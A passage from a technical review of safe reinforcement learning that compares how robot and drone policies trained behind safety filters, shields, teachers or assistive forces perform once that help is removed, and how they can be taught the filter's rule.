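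At a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter. But the spread was more than three times as large without it, so some flights must still have gone badly. At a weight of 100, the results were steadier but the return was slightly lower.

All of these policies broke the safety limits when the filter was off, although less often at higher penalty weights. Losing safety and losing the ability to do the task are therefore different failures, since a large penalty preserved the policies' ability to do the task but did not fully prevent violations. Small differences from what the filter would have executed hardly affect how well a drone follows a route, but they can take it across a boundary, particularly if the best route runs along it. The agents in the first row of the docking table had the same problem, as did the corridor vehicle that reached its destination by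 driving through the forbidden strip.

A designer who tuned the penalty with the filter on would have chosen a weight of 1, which gave the highest filtered return. That would have been a poor choice, because the policy could not fly the route without the filter, and raising the weight to 10 would have reduced the filtered return by less than 2 percent.

The violations are harder to interpret because the reward conflicted with the constraints. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the position limits 5 percent inside the full extent of the figure-eight, so a drone that followed the route perfectly had to leave the permitted area. The speed limit probably also conflicted with the task. If the drone moves in a sine wave along the two-metre axis, as in a standard figure-eight, it has to reach about 2.5 metres per second, but the limit was 2. Some violations may therefore reflect a policy optimizing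 its reward rather than a failure to learn from the filter. A task whose ideal solution lies inside the limits would distinguish between these explanations.

Policies trained without the filter also broke the limits. They averaged between 207 and 229 points when flying without it and between 199 and 210 with it. The filter's corrections interfered with their flying because they had trained without them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues take their results as a warning against removing the filter, even after training with a penalty.

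### Newer tests of the penalty

The clearest recent test is *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), which trained policies with only a filter, only a penalty, both or neither. A simulated robot had to cross a square area to a goal without hitting randomly placed obstacles. The penalty depended on how far the proposed action broke the filter's safety condition and how much the filter would have changed that action, so the researchers could calculate it even when no filter was correcting the actions. They tested each policy in 1,000 new layouts.

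| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The penalty made almost no visible difference with the filter on, but it raised success from 38.7 to 92.7 percent with the filter off. This supports the prediction from human guidance that learners learn least from correction that gives no information about the error.

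The filter-only policy also did worse than the one trained with neither, so the filter seems to have done some harm here, unlike in the docking task. A likely reason is that the ordinary reward already included a penalty for collisions, which only the unfiltered robots received.

Once training included the penalty, the filter contributed little to the final policy. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 percent is too small to mean much. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did somewhat better than the penalty-only policy (91.7 percent against 87.6). The filter's more important benefit was preventing collisions while the robot was learning.

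Yang and colleagues then used the combined method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Without a filter, the robot walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high on which a policy trained without the method stumbled. The robot experiments included no policy trained with the filter alone, so the evidence about dependence comes from the simulation.

Gadipudi and colleagues retested the method with teams of robots and found that success with one robot did not carry over to crowded spaces. The table shows their results for policies that observed the whole scene, over three seeds with 100 episodes each. "Direct speed control" means a robot can change its velocity instantly, while robots with "acceleration control" need time to stop or turn.

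| Robots and obstacles | Collisions, direct speed control | Collisions, acceleration control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 3.3% | 23.7% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 20.7% | 67.3% |

In the most crowded setting, policies with direct speed control that saw only their surroundings collided in 4.7 percent of episodes, but none of the robots reached its goal, so the low collision rate did not mean the policies worked. Gadipudi and colleagues were comparing the method with one of their own, so they had little incentive to tune it as carefully as its inventors might. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if policies learn from the penalty a rule that works in simple situations but fails when several constraints apply at once.

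A log of the filter's interventions can sometimes provide similar evidence. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that chose both how to steer a machine and how long to wait before the next command. Each override by the filter carried a 100-point penalty, far more than the policy could gain in a single step. In tests, their policy for hovering a simulated drone never triggered the filter, even when the researchers changed the drone's mass by 30 percent or disturbed its thrust, so these runs would have gone the same way without the filter.

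Another of their policies, which balanced a pole on a moving cart, triggered the filter on only 0.04 percent of steps under normal conditions but on 13.9 percent when the mass was 30 percent lower. A policy can therefore look independent of its filter on the machine it trained on and still need the filter on a slightly different one. Training with varied masses removed this sensitivity. Haroon and colleagues also report results for agents without a filter, but those agents had trained without one, so the results do not show what happens when a filter is removed after training.

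### Comparison agents that learned from real failures

Unlike the filtered agents, the best unfiltered agents in these experiments could learn from their own failures. The unshielded snake learned from its crashes, and the safest unfiltered spacecraft learned from penalties for speeding. That experience may explain why they performed better, so their results do not prove that corrections themselves teach bad habits.

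Yang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating these explanations, because the penalty gave filtered and unfiltered learners the same information about unsafe proposals. The two then performed about equally well without a filter, so the missing information seems to have mattered more than the corrections, at least in that task.

Training without a filter does not guarantee safety either. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent learned to cross a grid containing lava with a reasonable reward, but it kept having safety violations throughout training. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that unshielded agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one of its environments. A filtered policy that fails without its filter may therefore be no worse than one produced by ordinary training. To check,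 experimenters need to include agents trained with the same reward but no filter, as Hamilton and colleagues did.

Most of these tests also began in favourable conditions. The spacecraft started at rest and far from its target, the drone started in states from which the filter could keep it safe, and Yang and colleagues always placed their robot clear of obstacles. A careless policy will still get into trouble from such a start, but a careful one may pass without leaving the states it knows from training. None of these researchers deliberately started a policy in states that its filter had kept it out of during training, so the prediction that filtered policies will do worst in unfamiliar states remains largely untested.

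## Withdrawing the filter gradually

The experiments above kept the filter on throughout training and then removed it all at once, when the policy could no longer learn from its mistakes. A designer can instead withdraw the filter during training. Carr and colleagues found that gradual withdrawal led to about a hundredth as many safety violations as sudden withdrawal.

### Sudden and gradual removal of a shield

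Carr and colleagues used six small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of its environment. In one, it crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move will take it. In another, a rover with noisy sensors must cross the grid without running out of power. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and masks any action that could lead to failure from any of those states. Building the shield requires knowing which outcomes each action can have, but not their probabilities.

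The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm that makes actions more likely when the episodes containing them go well. Some agents had no shield, some had one throughout, and the rest had one fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. For this last group, Carr and colleagues then either switched the shield off or applied it with a probability that fell over time from 1 to 0.

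| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

These are averages over the six tasks. Carr and colleagues label them violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one, so they must be totals. The second column seems to cover 5,000 episodes like the first, though neither the paper nor its appendix explains the count further. If it does, agents that never had a shield still broke the safety rule in about 20 percent of episodes after training, compared with 10 percent when the shield was removed suddenly and 0.1 percent when it was removed gradually.

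The second column is the fairer comparison, because a fading shield still blocks some unsafe actions and so lowers the count during training. Agents whose shield faded ended up safer despite having less unshielded practice than agents that lost the shield at once, so more practice without the shield can't explain their advantage.

### Why fading worked here

After 1,000 episodes of training with a mask, the policy may have learned how to reach the goal but still assign substantial probability to unsafe actions, because it has never encountered their consequences.

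Suppose a trip takes 20 steps, and at each step the policy gives 10 percent probability to an action that would cause a crash. With the shield on, every trip succeeds. If the shield disappears, the chance of finishing a trip is

$$(1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.12,$$

and more than half of all trips end within seven steps. The agent now rarely reaches the goal, so it has few good episodes to learn from. If the shield instead still works on 95 percent of steps, the chance of finishing is

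$$(1 - 0.1 \times 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.90.$$

The agent still makes plenty of successful trips, so the occasional crash stands out. As the agent learns to avoid the unsafe actions, the designer can apply the shield less often without causing many more crashes.

Fading thus lets a competent policy make a few unfiltered errors and experience their consequences. In the maze, a trap deducts 1,000 points. An empty battery ends the rover's trip, so the rover misses the reward of 10 for arriving but loses no points.

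Gradually withdrawing the shield is unsuitable where even one accident is unacceptable. The agents had 27 accidents while the shield faded, and the finished policies still had about one per thousand episodes. At that rate, a delivery robot that made 200 trips a day would have an accident about every five days. Carr and colleagues give an example in which breaking the shield's rule would be "unfortunate but not safety-critical". A designer could also fade the shield in simulation, where crashes do no damage, if the simulation is accurate enough.

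The experiment also doesn't isolate retention, because the agents kept learning for 4,000 episodes after the withdrawal began, so the final violation counts reflect what they learned both behind the shield and afterwards. To separate the two, an experimenter could freeze the policy at episode 1,000 and run it without the shield. Shielded practice seems to have helped, since even the agents that lost the shield suddenly had half as many final violations as those that never had one. Carr and colleagues attribute this to early experience of reaching the goal. In the maze, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 with it.

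It is less clear whether other algorithms would give the same result. Carr and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms but counted violations only for REINFORCE. Their appendix also includes tests of removing the shield from DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, but it plots only reward. The docking experiments showed that policies with similar rewards can differ greatly in safety.

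### A teacher that changes its interventions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) tried to prepare a policy for unsupervised operation without any accidents during training. They used a "teacher", a program that chooses among a few interventions to rescue the learner. Each intervention has a set of trigger states surrounding the dangerous ones. When the learner enters a trigger state, the teacher moves it somewhere safe.

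The teacher also limits how often the learner may need rescuing, and the learning algorithm penalizes the learner for exceeding the limit, much like a correction penalty. Turchetta and colleagues proved that if the limits are strict enough, any policy that respects them is also safe without the teacher. Without the teacher, the learner can fail only where the teacher used to rescue it or where a rescue would not have worked. If both are rare enough during training, failures will be rare afterwards.

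The teacher switches to the next intervention when the learner's average return is high enough and its violation rate is low enough. To find the best order and thresholds, the researchers trained 30 learners one after another and adjusted the teacher's schedule based on how well they did.

The test environment was Frozen Lake, a grid where the learner has to reach a goal without falling into the water and one move in five goes sideways. A "soft reset" puts the learner back one step, while a "hard reset" sends it back to the start. The resulting schedule began with soft resets and later switched to hard ones. The table shows how the final policies performed without the teacher.

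| Training | Reached the goal | Accidents during training |
|---|---|---|
| Soft resets, then hard resets | 96% | 0 |
| Soft resets only, one step from the water | 85% | 0 |
| Soft resets only, two steps from the water | 83% | 0 |
| Hard resets only | 0% | 0 |
| Schedule from an earlier method | 57% | 0 |
| No teacher | 77% | 3,076 |

Learners with only soft resets stopped improving early. During training they lost one step when they made a mistake, but without the teacher a mistake ended the episode. Learners with only hard resets never explored far enough to find the goal. Changing the intervention was not enough by itself, since the schedule from the earlier method did worse than soft resets alone. That method has to try out the interventions again with every learner, which uses up training time.

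The second task was to land a simulated spacecraft. The teacher caught the craft whenever it strayed outside a funnel above the landing pad, and the best schedule switched from a narrow funnel to a wide one during training. Learners trained on this schedule then landed successfully 89 percent of the time without the teacher, compared with 79 percent for those trained with only the wide funnel and 73 percent for those trained with only the narrow one. Learners that never had a teacher also reached 89 percent, but they had about 1,250 accidents each during training, compared with fewer than two under the schedule.

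This is closer to a retention test than the experiment by Carr and colleagues, because learning had stopped when the teacher was removed. It also suggests that a policy can learn to act safely without the teacher, even if it never experiences a real accident, as long as each rescue counts against it during training. However, the teacher was not phased out completely during training. It became stricter or intervened less often, and was then removed all at once.

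The search for a schedule could also cause accidents, because Turchetta and colleagues scored each of the 30 learners by running its final policy without the teacher. A designer might avoid this risk by searching in simulation. The landing schedule also worked for learners with noisy sensors or a smaller neural network, so designers may not need to retune a schedule for every learner.

### Forces that hold a robot up

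Designers of walking robots often gradually withdraw a different kind of help, a simulated force that supports the robot while it learns. The force does not check the robot's actions as a filter does, but a policy can come to depend on it in the same way.

Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, trained animated characters with one force that kept them from toppling sideways and another that pushed them forward. They tried two ways of reducing these forces as the character improved. The first cut them whenever the character earned at least 80 percent of its return with full help, choosing the largest cut that still left it with 60 percent. The second followed a fixed series of cuts, making each one only after the character had stayed balanced for six seconds and earned 70 percent of its original return. Both methods produced characters that walked and ran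 unaided, and the second needed about half as much training data.

Without the forces, the same algorithm usually produced characters that stood still or slowly fell over. A two-legged character could learn to walk without them if the researchers reduced the penalty for effort, but it moved jerkily and used about three times as much torque.

In one failed attempt, Yu and colleagues replaced the sideways force with two walls, which they moved apart as training progressed. The character learned to lean on a wall to avoid the penalty for falling. As the gap widened, it leaned further, until the walls were too far apart to hold it up and it fell. Like a safety filter, a wall acts only at a boundary, and nothing in the reward discouraged leaning on it. Gradual withdrawal can therefore preserve a bad habit if the policy keeps adapting to whatever help is left.

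Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a similar force in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* to teach a 35 kg humanoid robot to stand up. The force pulled the robot upward with 200 newtons, more than half its weight. The pull dropped by 20 newtons each time the robot's head reached a target height by the end of an episode. Policies trained this way stood up in at least 94 percent of simulated attempts on each of four kinds of terrain. Policies trained without the pull succeeded only when they started on a raised platform. The real robot, which had no such help, stood up in all 20 attempts.

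Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots*, trained a second program to decide how much force to apply to help the robot. The limit on this force shrank by a fifth whenever the force in use fell below half the limit, and shrank further once the robot had mastered the skill. The researchers also switched off parts of the force at random, with a probability of 20 percent. The robot reached the hardest walking terrain after about 4,000 rounds of training, compared with 10,000 for a robot that never had help. In a dancing task, the force took longer to fade without the random interruptions. This suggests that brief losses of help reduce dependence, although the researchers seem to have used only one random seed for each version.

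Other designs combine several safeguards. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the force separately for each segment of a movement, so that help lasts longest where the robot fails most often. *HuMBLE* (2026) also ties the force to how well the robot follows a movement, and it always keeps the force below full support so that the policy does not adapt too closely to the assisted physics. At first, *FootQuery* (2026) lowers the limits on the force only if the robot survives at least half of its recent episodes and needs clearly less force than the next limit allows. It then reduces the remaining support to zero over 168,000 steps, whether or not the robot is ready.

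Withdrawing help gradually does not always work. *DexMachina* (2025) tested an earlier method for training robot hands that starts with easier settings for gravity, friction and accuracy, then gradually makes them realistic. The policy did well at first, but its performance fell as the settings changed and did not recover.

The successful examples are also weaker evidence for fading than they seem. Yu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues compared faded help with no help, and so did Cao and colleagues in their walking test. Their results show that temporary support can help a policy learn a hard skill and that the policy can eventually perform it without the support. Showing that gradual withdrawal matters would also require a comparison with policies that lost the same support all at once.

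### How far the human results agree

These results only partly match those of the human experiments, which supported help that adapts to the learner's success, as most of the machine schemes do, but gave mixed results for fixed fading schedules. Carr and colleagues found a very large benefit from a fixed schedule. The comparisons differ, however, because in the human studies the group with constant help usually had no practice without it before the test, while the agents that suddenly lost their shield had 4,000 episodes to adapt. The experiment by Turchetta and colleagues is closer to the human design, and there a schedule based on success beat the best constant intervention by 11 percentage points on Frozen Lake and 10 in the landing task. One direct comparison with one algorithm therefore strongly supports the prediction that fading beats sudden removal, but none of these experiments tested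 whether withdrawal based on success works better than withdrawal on a fixed schedule.

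## Teaching the policy the filter's rule

A policy trained with a fading shield learns from a few accidents. When no accidents are acceptable, the policy has to learn the filter's rule without ever breaking it, and ordinary filtered training gives it little to learn from. The corridor vehicle, for example, collects no data from the forbidden strip beside the wall. This lack of data is a coverage gap. Action aliasing is a separate problem that hides the consequences of bad proposals in states the policy does visit, so solving one problem may not solve the other.

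### How small errors compound

The gap does no harm while the filter is on. Gadipudi and colleagues proved that, if the filter strictly enforces its rule, removing it doesn't change the policy's path until the policy proposes an action the filter would have changed. After that, the policy may be in a state it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Researchers had already met this problem in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. If each step costs at most 1, the learner's total cost $J(\pi)$ over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's cost $J(\pi^*)$ by an amount that grows with the square of the episode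 length:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square appears because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Suppose a trip takes 200 steps and the learner errs at one step in 1,000. If it recovered from every error immediately, it would average 0.2 bad steps per trip. If it never recovered from its first error, it would average about 19. Without recovery, doubling the trip to 400 steps would raise the average to about 70, nearly four times as many.

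A filtered policy is in a similar position even if it doesn't copy an expert. It trained on states that it and the filter produced together, but it now acts without the filter.

Ross and colleagues showed the effect in a racing game where a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. A program learned to steer from a human player's laps. Training on more laps did not reduce its falls, because the player drove almost the same good lap each time and so never showed how to get back from the edge. They found the same thing in Super Mario Bros., where the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The learner sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get out.

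Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner drive while the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reaches. The program then retrains on all the data collected so far and drives again. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell. The bound also improves, to roughly

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ now measures errors in states that the learner itself reached, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. When recovery is easy, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the trip. When one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

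Later theory suggests that data from outside the expert's path matters even more for robots. In tasks with a limited set of actions, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) found that a different training loss can remove the harmful effect of task length, according to a summary in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). But for continuous actions, such as speeds, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with task length in the worst case, and that longer demonstrations do not help.

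DAgger suits a video game, where falling off the track does no damage. On a real robot, letting the learner act without the filter would cause the collisions that the filter is meant to prevent.

### Dangers that a learner stops meeting

Even an agent that has had accidents can forget how to avoid them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows this in a very simple game. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past the top. A DQN agent quickly learned to avoid the edge, but as training continued, it came to always move right and started falling again. While the agent was avoiding the edge, states near it made up a vanishing share of the training data, and nothing kept the network's estimates for those states accurate.

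A perfect filter puts a learner in this position from the start, and it could also undo earlier learning. If engineers train a policy in a simulator where it crashes, then continue its training behind a filter on the real machine, the new data will contain nothing to reinforce what it learned about avoiding crashes.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, called a fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. Half of its training examples always come from a separate store of dangerous states, so these never disappear from the data. The agent loses reward in proportion to the predicted danger. In the hill game, agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes, while replaying catastrophes more often did not help. The results were less clear in Seaquest, an Atari game, where agents with a fear model scored higher but lost lives about as often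 as ordinary agents. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a safety filter alongside a policy, also keeps old unsafe and near-boundary experience to limit forgetting.

A fear model needs some catastrophes to learn from, and a perfect filter allows none. But the filter can calculate which actions are unsafe without anyone trying them, and a designer can use those calculations to teach the policy.

### Ending the episode at every intervention

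*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) treats every intervention as the end of the episode. Its filter estimates the chance of an eventual accident if the robot takes the proposed action and then hands over to a backup controller, and the chance if the backup takes over immediately. The backup takes over when the first chance exceeds the second by more than a set threshold.

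The robot carries on safely, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the episode ended at the intervention with a reward of −1. All ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a real accident only stops the agent from earning more, so training penalizes an intervention more than a crash.

This rule limits how much can go wrong when the filter is removed. Removal matters only in episodes where the filter would have stepped in, and a policy that scores close to the maximum under this rule cannot trigger the filter often. If $p$ is the size of the penalty and $\varepsilon$ is how far the policy's score falls short of the best possible one, Wagener and colleagues proved that

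$$P(\text{accident, filter off}) \le P(\text{accident, filter on}) + \frac{\varepsilon}{p},$$

where both probabilities give somewhat less weight to later accidents.

In practice, the guarantee is useful only if training comes very close to the best possible score. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent can earn up to 100 points. Coming within 1 point of the best score would usually count as excellent training, but with a penalty of 1, as in the paper's main theorem, the formula would still allow any accident rate. A penalty of 100 would reduce the allowed added risk to 1 percent, if training still came equally close to the best score.

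The larger penalty weakens a second guarantee, which limits how far the learned policy's performance can fall below that of the best policy for the original task. If that best policy would trigger the filter 5 percent of the time, the learned policy could fall short by up to 11 points under the larger penalty and up to 6 under the smaller one.

The filter must also permit some other action wherever it forbids one. Otherwise a policy may collect reward on its way to a state with no permitted action and accept the penalty there. Wagener and colleagues had this problem with the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, when they required one part of its body to stay within a range of heights. A simple filter predicted the height after the next action and reset the robot if the action looked unsafe. It prevented every violation during training, but the policies were consistently unsafe without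 it. Filters that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe on their own.

Wagener and colleagues suspect that the simple filter sometimes intervened in states where every available action was already unsafe. A reset can rescue the robot from such a state, but the policy cannot choose to reset. The policy needed to learn to turn back earlier, and the filter's interventions did not show where.

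Their guarantee applies to episodes that begin in the usual starting states. In those episodes, the policy stays out of the coverage gap but doesn't learn what to do there, so a push or a gust of wind could still put the robot in a state it cannot handle.

### A reward built from the filter's condition

The penalty that made such a difference in Yang and colleagues' navigation task is also applied through the reward, but its size depends on how far each proposed action violates the filter's condition.

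In the corridor example, the vehicle is 50 cm from the wall and may move toward it at no more than 0.3 metres per second. If the policy proposes a speed $v$ and the filter executes $v_{\text{safe}}$, the added reward is

$$\min(0.3 - v,\ 0) \;+\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v - v_{\text{safe}})^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

Both parts are zero for a safe proposal. For an unsafe one, the first part grows steadily with the excess speed, so even a very unsafe policy gets a signal about which way to move. The second part measures the correction and never exceeds 1. Yang and colleagues multiplied the sum by 100 and set $\sigma$ to 0.5, so the penalty would be about 14 points for proposing 0.4 and about 113 for proposing 0.8, compared with 1 point for a collision in their task.

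The policy on their humanoid robot learned a rule from a filter that the robot could not have run itself. On stairs, the rule keeps the swinging foot from hitting the vertical face of the next step. The simulator provides the location of that face, but on stairs the real robot had no view of the terrain and had to infer the steps from the positions and movements of its own body. It still climbed wooden steps 14 cm high and concrete steps of different sizes outdoors. It did use a camera to avoid obstacles.

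The policy receives this reward only in states visited during filtered training, so the reward does not close the coverage gap. It can also make a policy too cautious. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained three robots this way to cross a space with four obstacles, the robots reached at most 13 percent of their goals even with the filter on. Every route through a crowded space passes close to something, which the reward discourages. Gadipudi and colleagues used SAC, while Yang and colleagues used PPO, so the algorithm may explain some of the difference in results.

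### Copying the filter's answers

A designer can also show the policy what to do. In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) first train a guide whose only task is to explore safely. A student policy then learns the real task and earns extra reward for actions the guide would be likely to choose. The extra reward shrinks as the student becomes safe.

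Gadipudi and colleagues use the filter itself as the teacher in a two-part method. In their simulations, disc-shaped robots with a radius of 15 cm start on a circle in a ten-metre arena, and each must reach the opposite side. Their paths therefore cross in the middle, where the obstacles are.

One part learns only from executed actions, using an existing algorithm called implicit Q-learning. In a standard algorithm such as SAC, the critic scores whatever the policy proposes, including unsafe actions whose consequences the filter has hidden. Implicit Q-learning scores only recorded actions. It estimates how good the better recorded actions are in each state, then trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out well. If the recorded speeds toward a wall are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, the policy is not trained to choose 0.8. Gadipudi and colleagues also gave extra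 weight to steps where the filter had stepped in.

The other part deals with the coverage gap. A filter is a calculation, so a designer can apply it to any state, including one that no robot has been in. For each training update, the program assembles 256 arrangements of robots and obstacles. About 40 percent place robots within 60 cm of an obstacle, a wall or each other, heading straight for it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with the positions randomly shifted. A simple controller generates an action toward the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to output the corrected action. Gadipudi and colleagues call this off-support safety-filter distillation. It resembles DAgger, except that the learner doesn't have to enter a dangerous state to get the teacher's correction for it.

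They tested each part alone and in combination, always without the filter. The robots in the table are controlled through their acceleration and see only nearby objects. They trained all policies with three robots and four obstacles, and the tests with sixteen robots used two obstacles.

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
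| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Copying only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| SAC and copying | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Executed actions and copying | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

With three robots, learning from executed actions removed most of the collisions, which suggests that aliasing caused much of SAC's failure. It did not help with sixteen robots, because the training data contained no crowds. Copying the filter's outputs helped in both cases, even with SAC. Policies trained only to copy the filter were the safest with sixteen robots but reached fewer goals, because without a reward they could not learn anything better than the simple controller.

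When robots saw only their surroundings, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across all the training settings. The reward-based method of Yang and colleagues had a collision rate of 44 percent in the hardest of these settings. Each setting had 300 episodes, so the full method's true collision rate in any one of them could still be as high as about 1 percent.

Policies that saw the whole scene did worse. With three robots and four obstacles, they collided in 7 to 8 percent of episodes. They cut through narrow gaps between obstacles, whereas robots with a limited view tended to wait.

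### From training loss to safety margin

Gadipudi and colleagues also proved a link between how well a policy copies the filter and how close it can come to a collision. The proof covers robots that can change their velocity instantly.

Let $h$ be a robot's distance, in metres, from a safety line 7.5 cm short of contact with an obstacle. The filter limits the robot's approach speed to $3h$ metres per second, which is 0.9 m/s at 30 cm from the line and zero on the line. Past the line, $h$ is negative, so the robot has to back away.

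The training loss measures the average squared difference between the policy's action and the filter's answer. If the filter's answer obeys the rule and the policy's velocity is within 0.05 metres per second of it, the policy can exceed the permitted approach speed by at most 0.05. Call this excess $\nu$. With 20 control steps per second, the distance obeys

$$h_{t+1} \ge 0.85\,h_t - 0.05\,\nu_t.$$

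Suppose the robot starts on the line and exceeds the limit by 0.05 metres per second at every step. It can be at most 2.5 mm over the line after one step and 4.6 mm after two. However long it continues, it never gets more than 1.7 cm over, which leaves 5.8 cm before contact. If the errors added up, the robot could use up the whole margin in 30 steps, or a second and a half. They don't add up because the rule requires the robot to retreat once it is over the line, and a policy that nearly copies the rule will come close to doing so. A collision is possible only if the excess reaches 0.225 metres per second at some point.

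This is how learning what to do inside the gap stops errors from compounding. But the calculation needs the policy to stay close to the filter's answers in every state the robot reaches, while the training loss is an average over states that the designers chose. To connect the two, Gadipudi and colleagues assume that the robot never visits any region more than $C$ times as often as training sampled it. With this coverage assumption, the chance of having hit a given obstacle at any one step is at most

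$$\frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{0.225^2},$$

where the average is over the training states.

The resulting bound is very loose. In one test with five robots, the root-mean-square excess was about 0.05. If $C$ is 1, the formula gives about 5 percent for each step. The sum over a 1,000-step episode exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing, although the policies collided in 0.7 percent of episodes. To guarantee at most 1 percent per episode, the root-mean-square excess would have to be below 1 millimetre per second.

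The chain of reasoning is more useful for diagnosis. Gadipudi and colleagues tested it on 75 trained policies and found that every step held where their theory applied. Among the 21 policies with direct speed control, those with a lower copying loss generally collided less.

For robots with acceleration control, including those in the table, the theory establishes much less. In the worst simulated approaches, the delay between control steps used up 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on measurements for these robots.

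### A copied rule in new situations

These methods show that a policy can learn a filter's rule when the rule is built into its training as a penalty, a graded reward or worked answers. Whether the policy has learned to act safely more generally depends on how it behaves in situations its training didn't cover.

Gadipudi and colleagues came closer than the earlier experiments to testing whether policies internalize safe behavior, because they examined what policies proposed in near-collision states that the filter had kept them out of. With acceleration control, policies trained by the full method broke the filter's rule by a typical 1.2 metres per second squared, compared with 9.1 for policies trained with SAC alone. Much of the 1.2 was unavoidable, since in some of the generated states the robot was moving too fast to stop. However, the program generated the test states the same way as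 the training states, so the result shows that the policies learned the rule but gives less evidence about how well that learning generalizes.

The learned rule generalized to some extent. Policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight. In tests with up to five small real drones in the air, 17 of 18 flights ended without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other.

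With sixteen robots, the policies followed the rule less closely. The typical violation during operation rose from 0.06 to 0.50 metres per second squared, although the policies and their training loss were the same. Some extra collisions were inevitable because more robots mean more encounters, but the crowds were also unlike anything in the policies' training.

A filter-off test run only on the training scenes would have missed this weakness. Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies with different weights on copying the filter. With three robots, every policy had a perfect safety record. With sixteen, the collision rate was 36 percent for the lowest weight and 1.3 percent for the highest.

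The designers also made the rule easy to copy by giving each robot the same input the filter uses, its distance from the safety line of every nearby object. A policy that had to work out distances from camera images might copy the rule less accurately. Copying the rule would not teach either policy to avoid a hazard that the rule leaves out.

The filter's output for one robot also depends on what its neighbours are about to do, which the robot cannot see, so no policy with a limited view can copy the filter exactly. Gadipudi and colleagues proved that robots with direct speed control can still avoid each other if each does half of the avoiding in every encounter. A robot that learned among neighbours running the same policy has no such guarantee next to a person or a robot that does not give way, and the experiments included neither case.

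## Keeping the filter in place, and what happens when it misses

If the filter is never removed, the policy doesn't need to be safe without it. Relying on the filter is then no more a fault than a car's reliance on its brakes. On this view, only the joint performance of policy and filter matters, and the two can together perform as well as any safe policy under ideal conditions.

### The case for a permanent filter

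In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove that an ordinary algorithm can train a policy behind a filter, with no safety term in the reward, and reach the same long-run return as the best policy that never fails, provided the policy also runs behind that filter after training. No practical algorithm can find that best policy by searching through every policy that never fails. Engineers often assume that a filter lowers performance because it blocks some of the actions that would earn the most.

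The filter must replace every unsafe action with a safe one and leave every safe action alone. An action counts as safe if the system can still avoid failure forever afterwards. Training must also start in states where safety is still possible, rewards must be bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter may change over time.

The main step of the proof is short. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, and let $F(s,a)$ be the reward for executing $a$ plus the discounted value of what follows. Then

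$$\max_{a}\ F(s,\phi(s,a)) \;=\; \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\ F(s,a).$$

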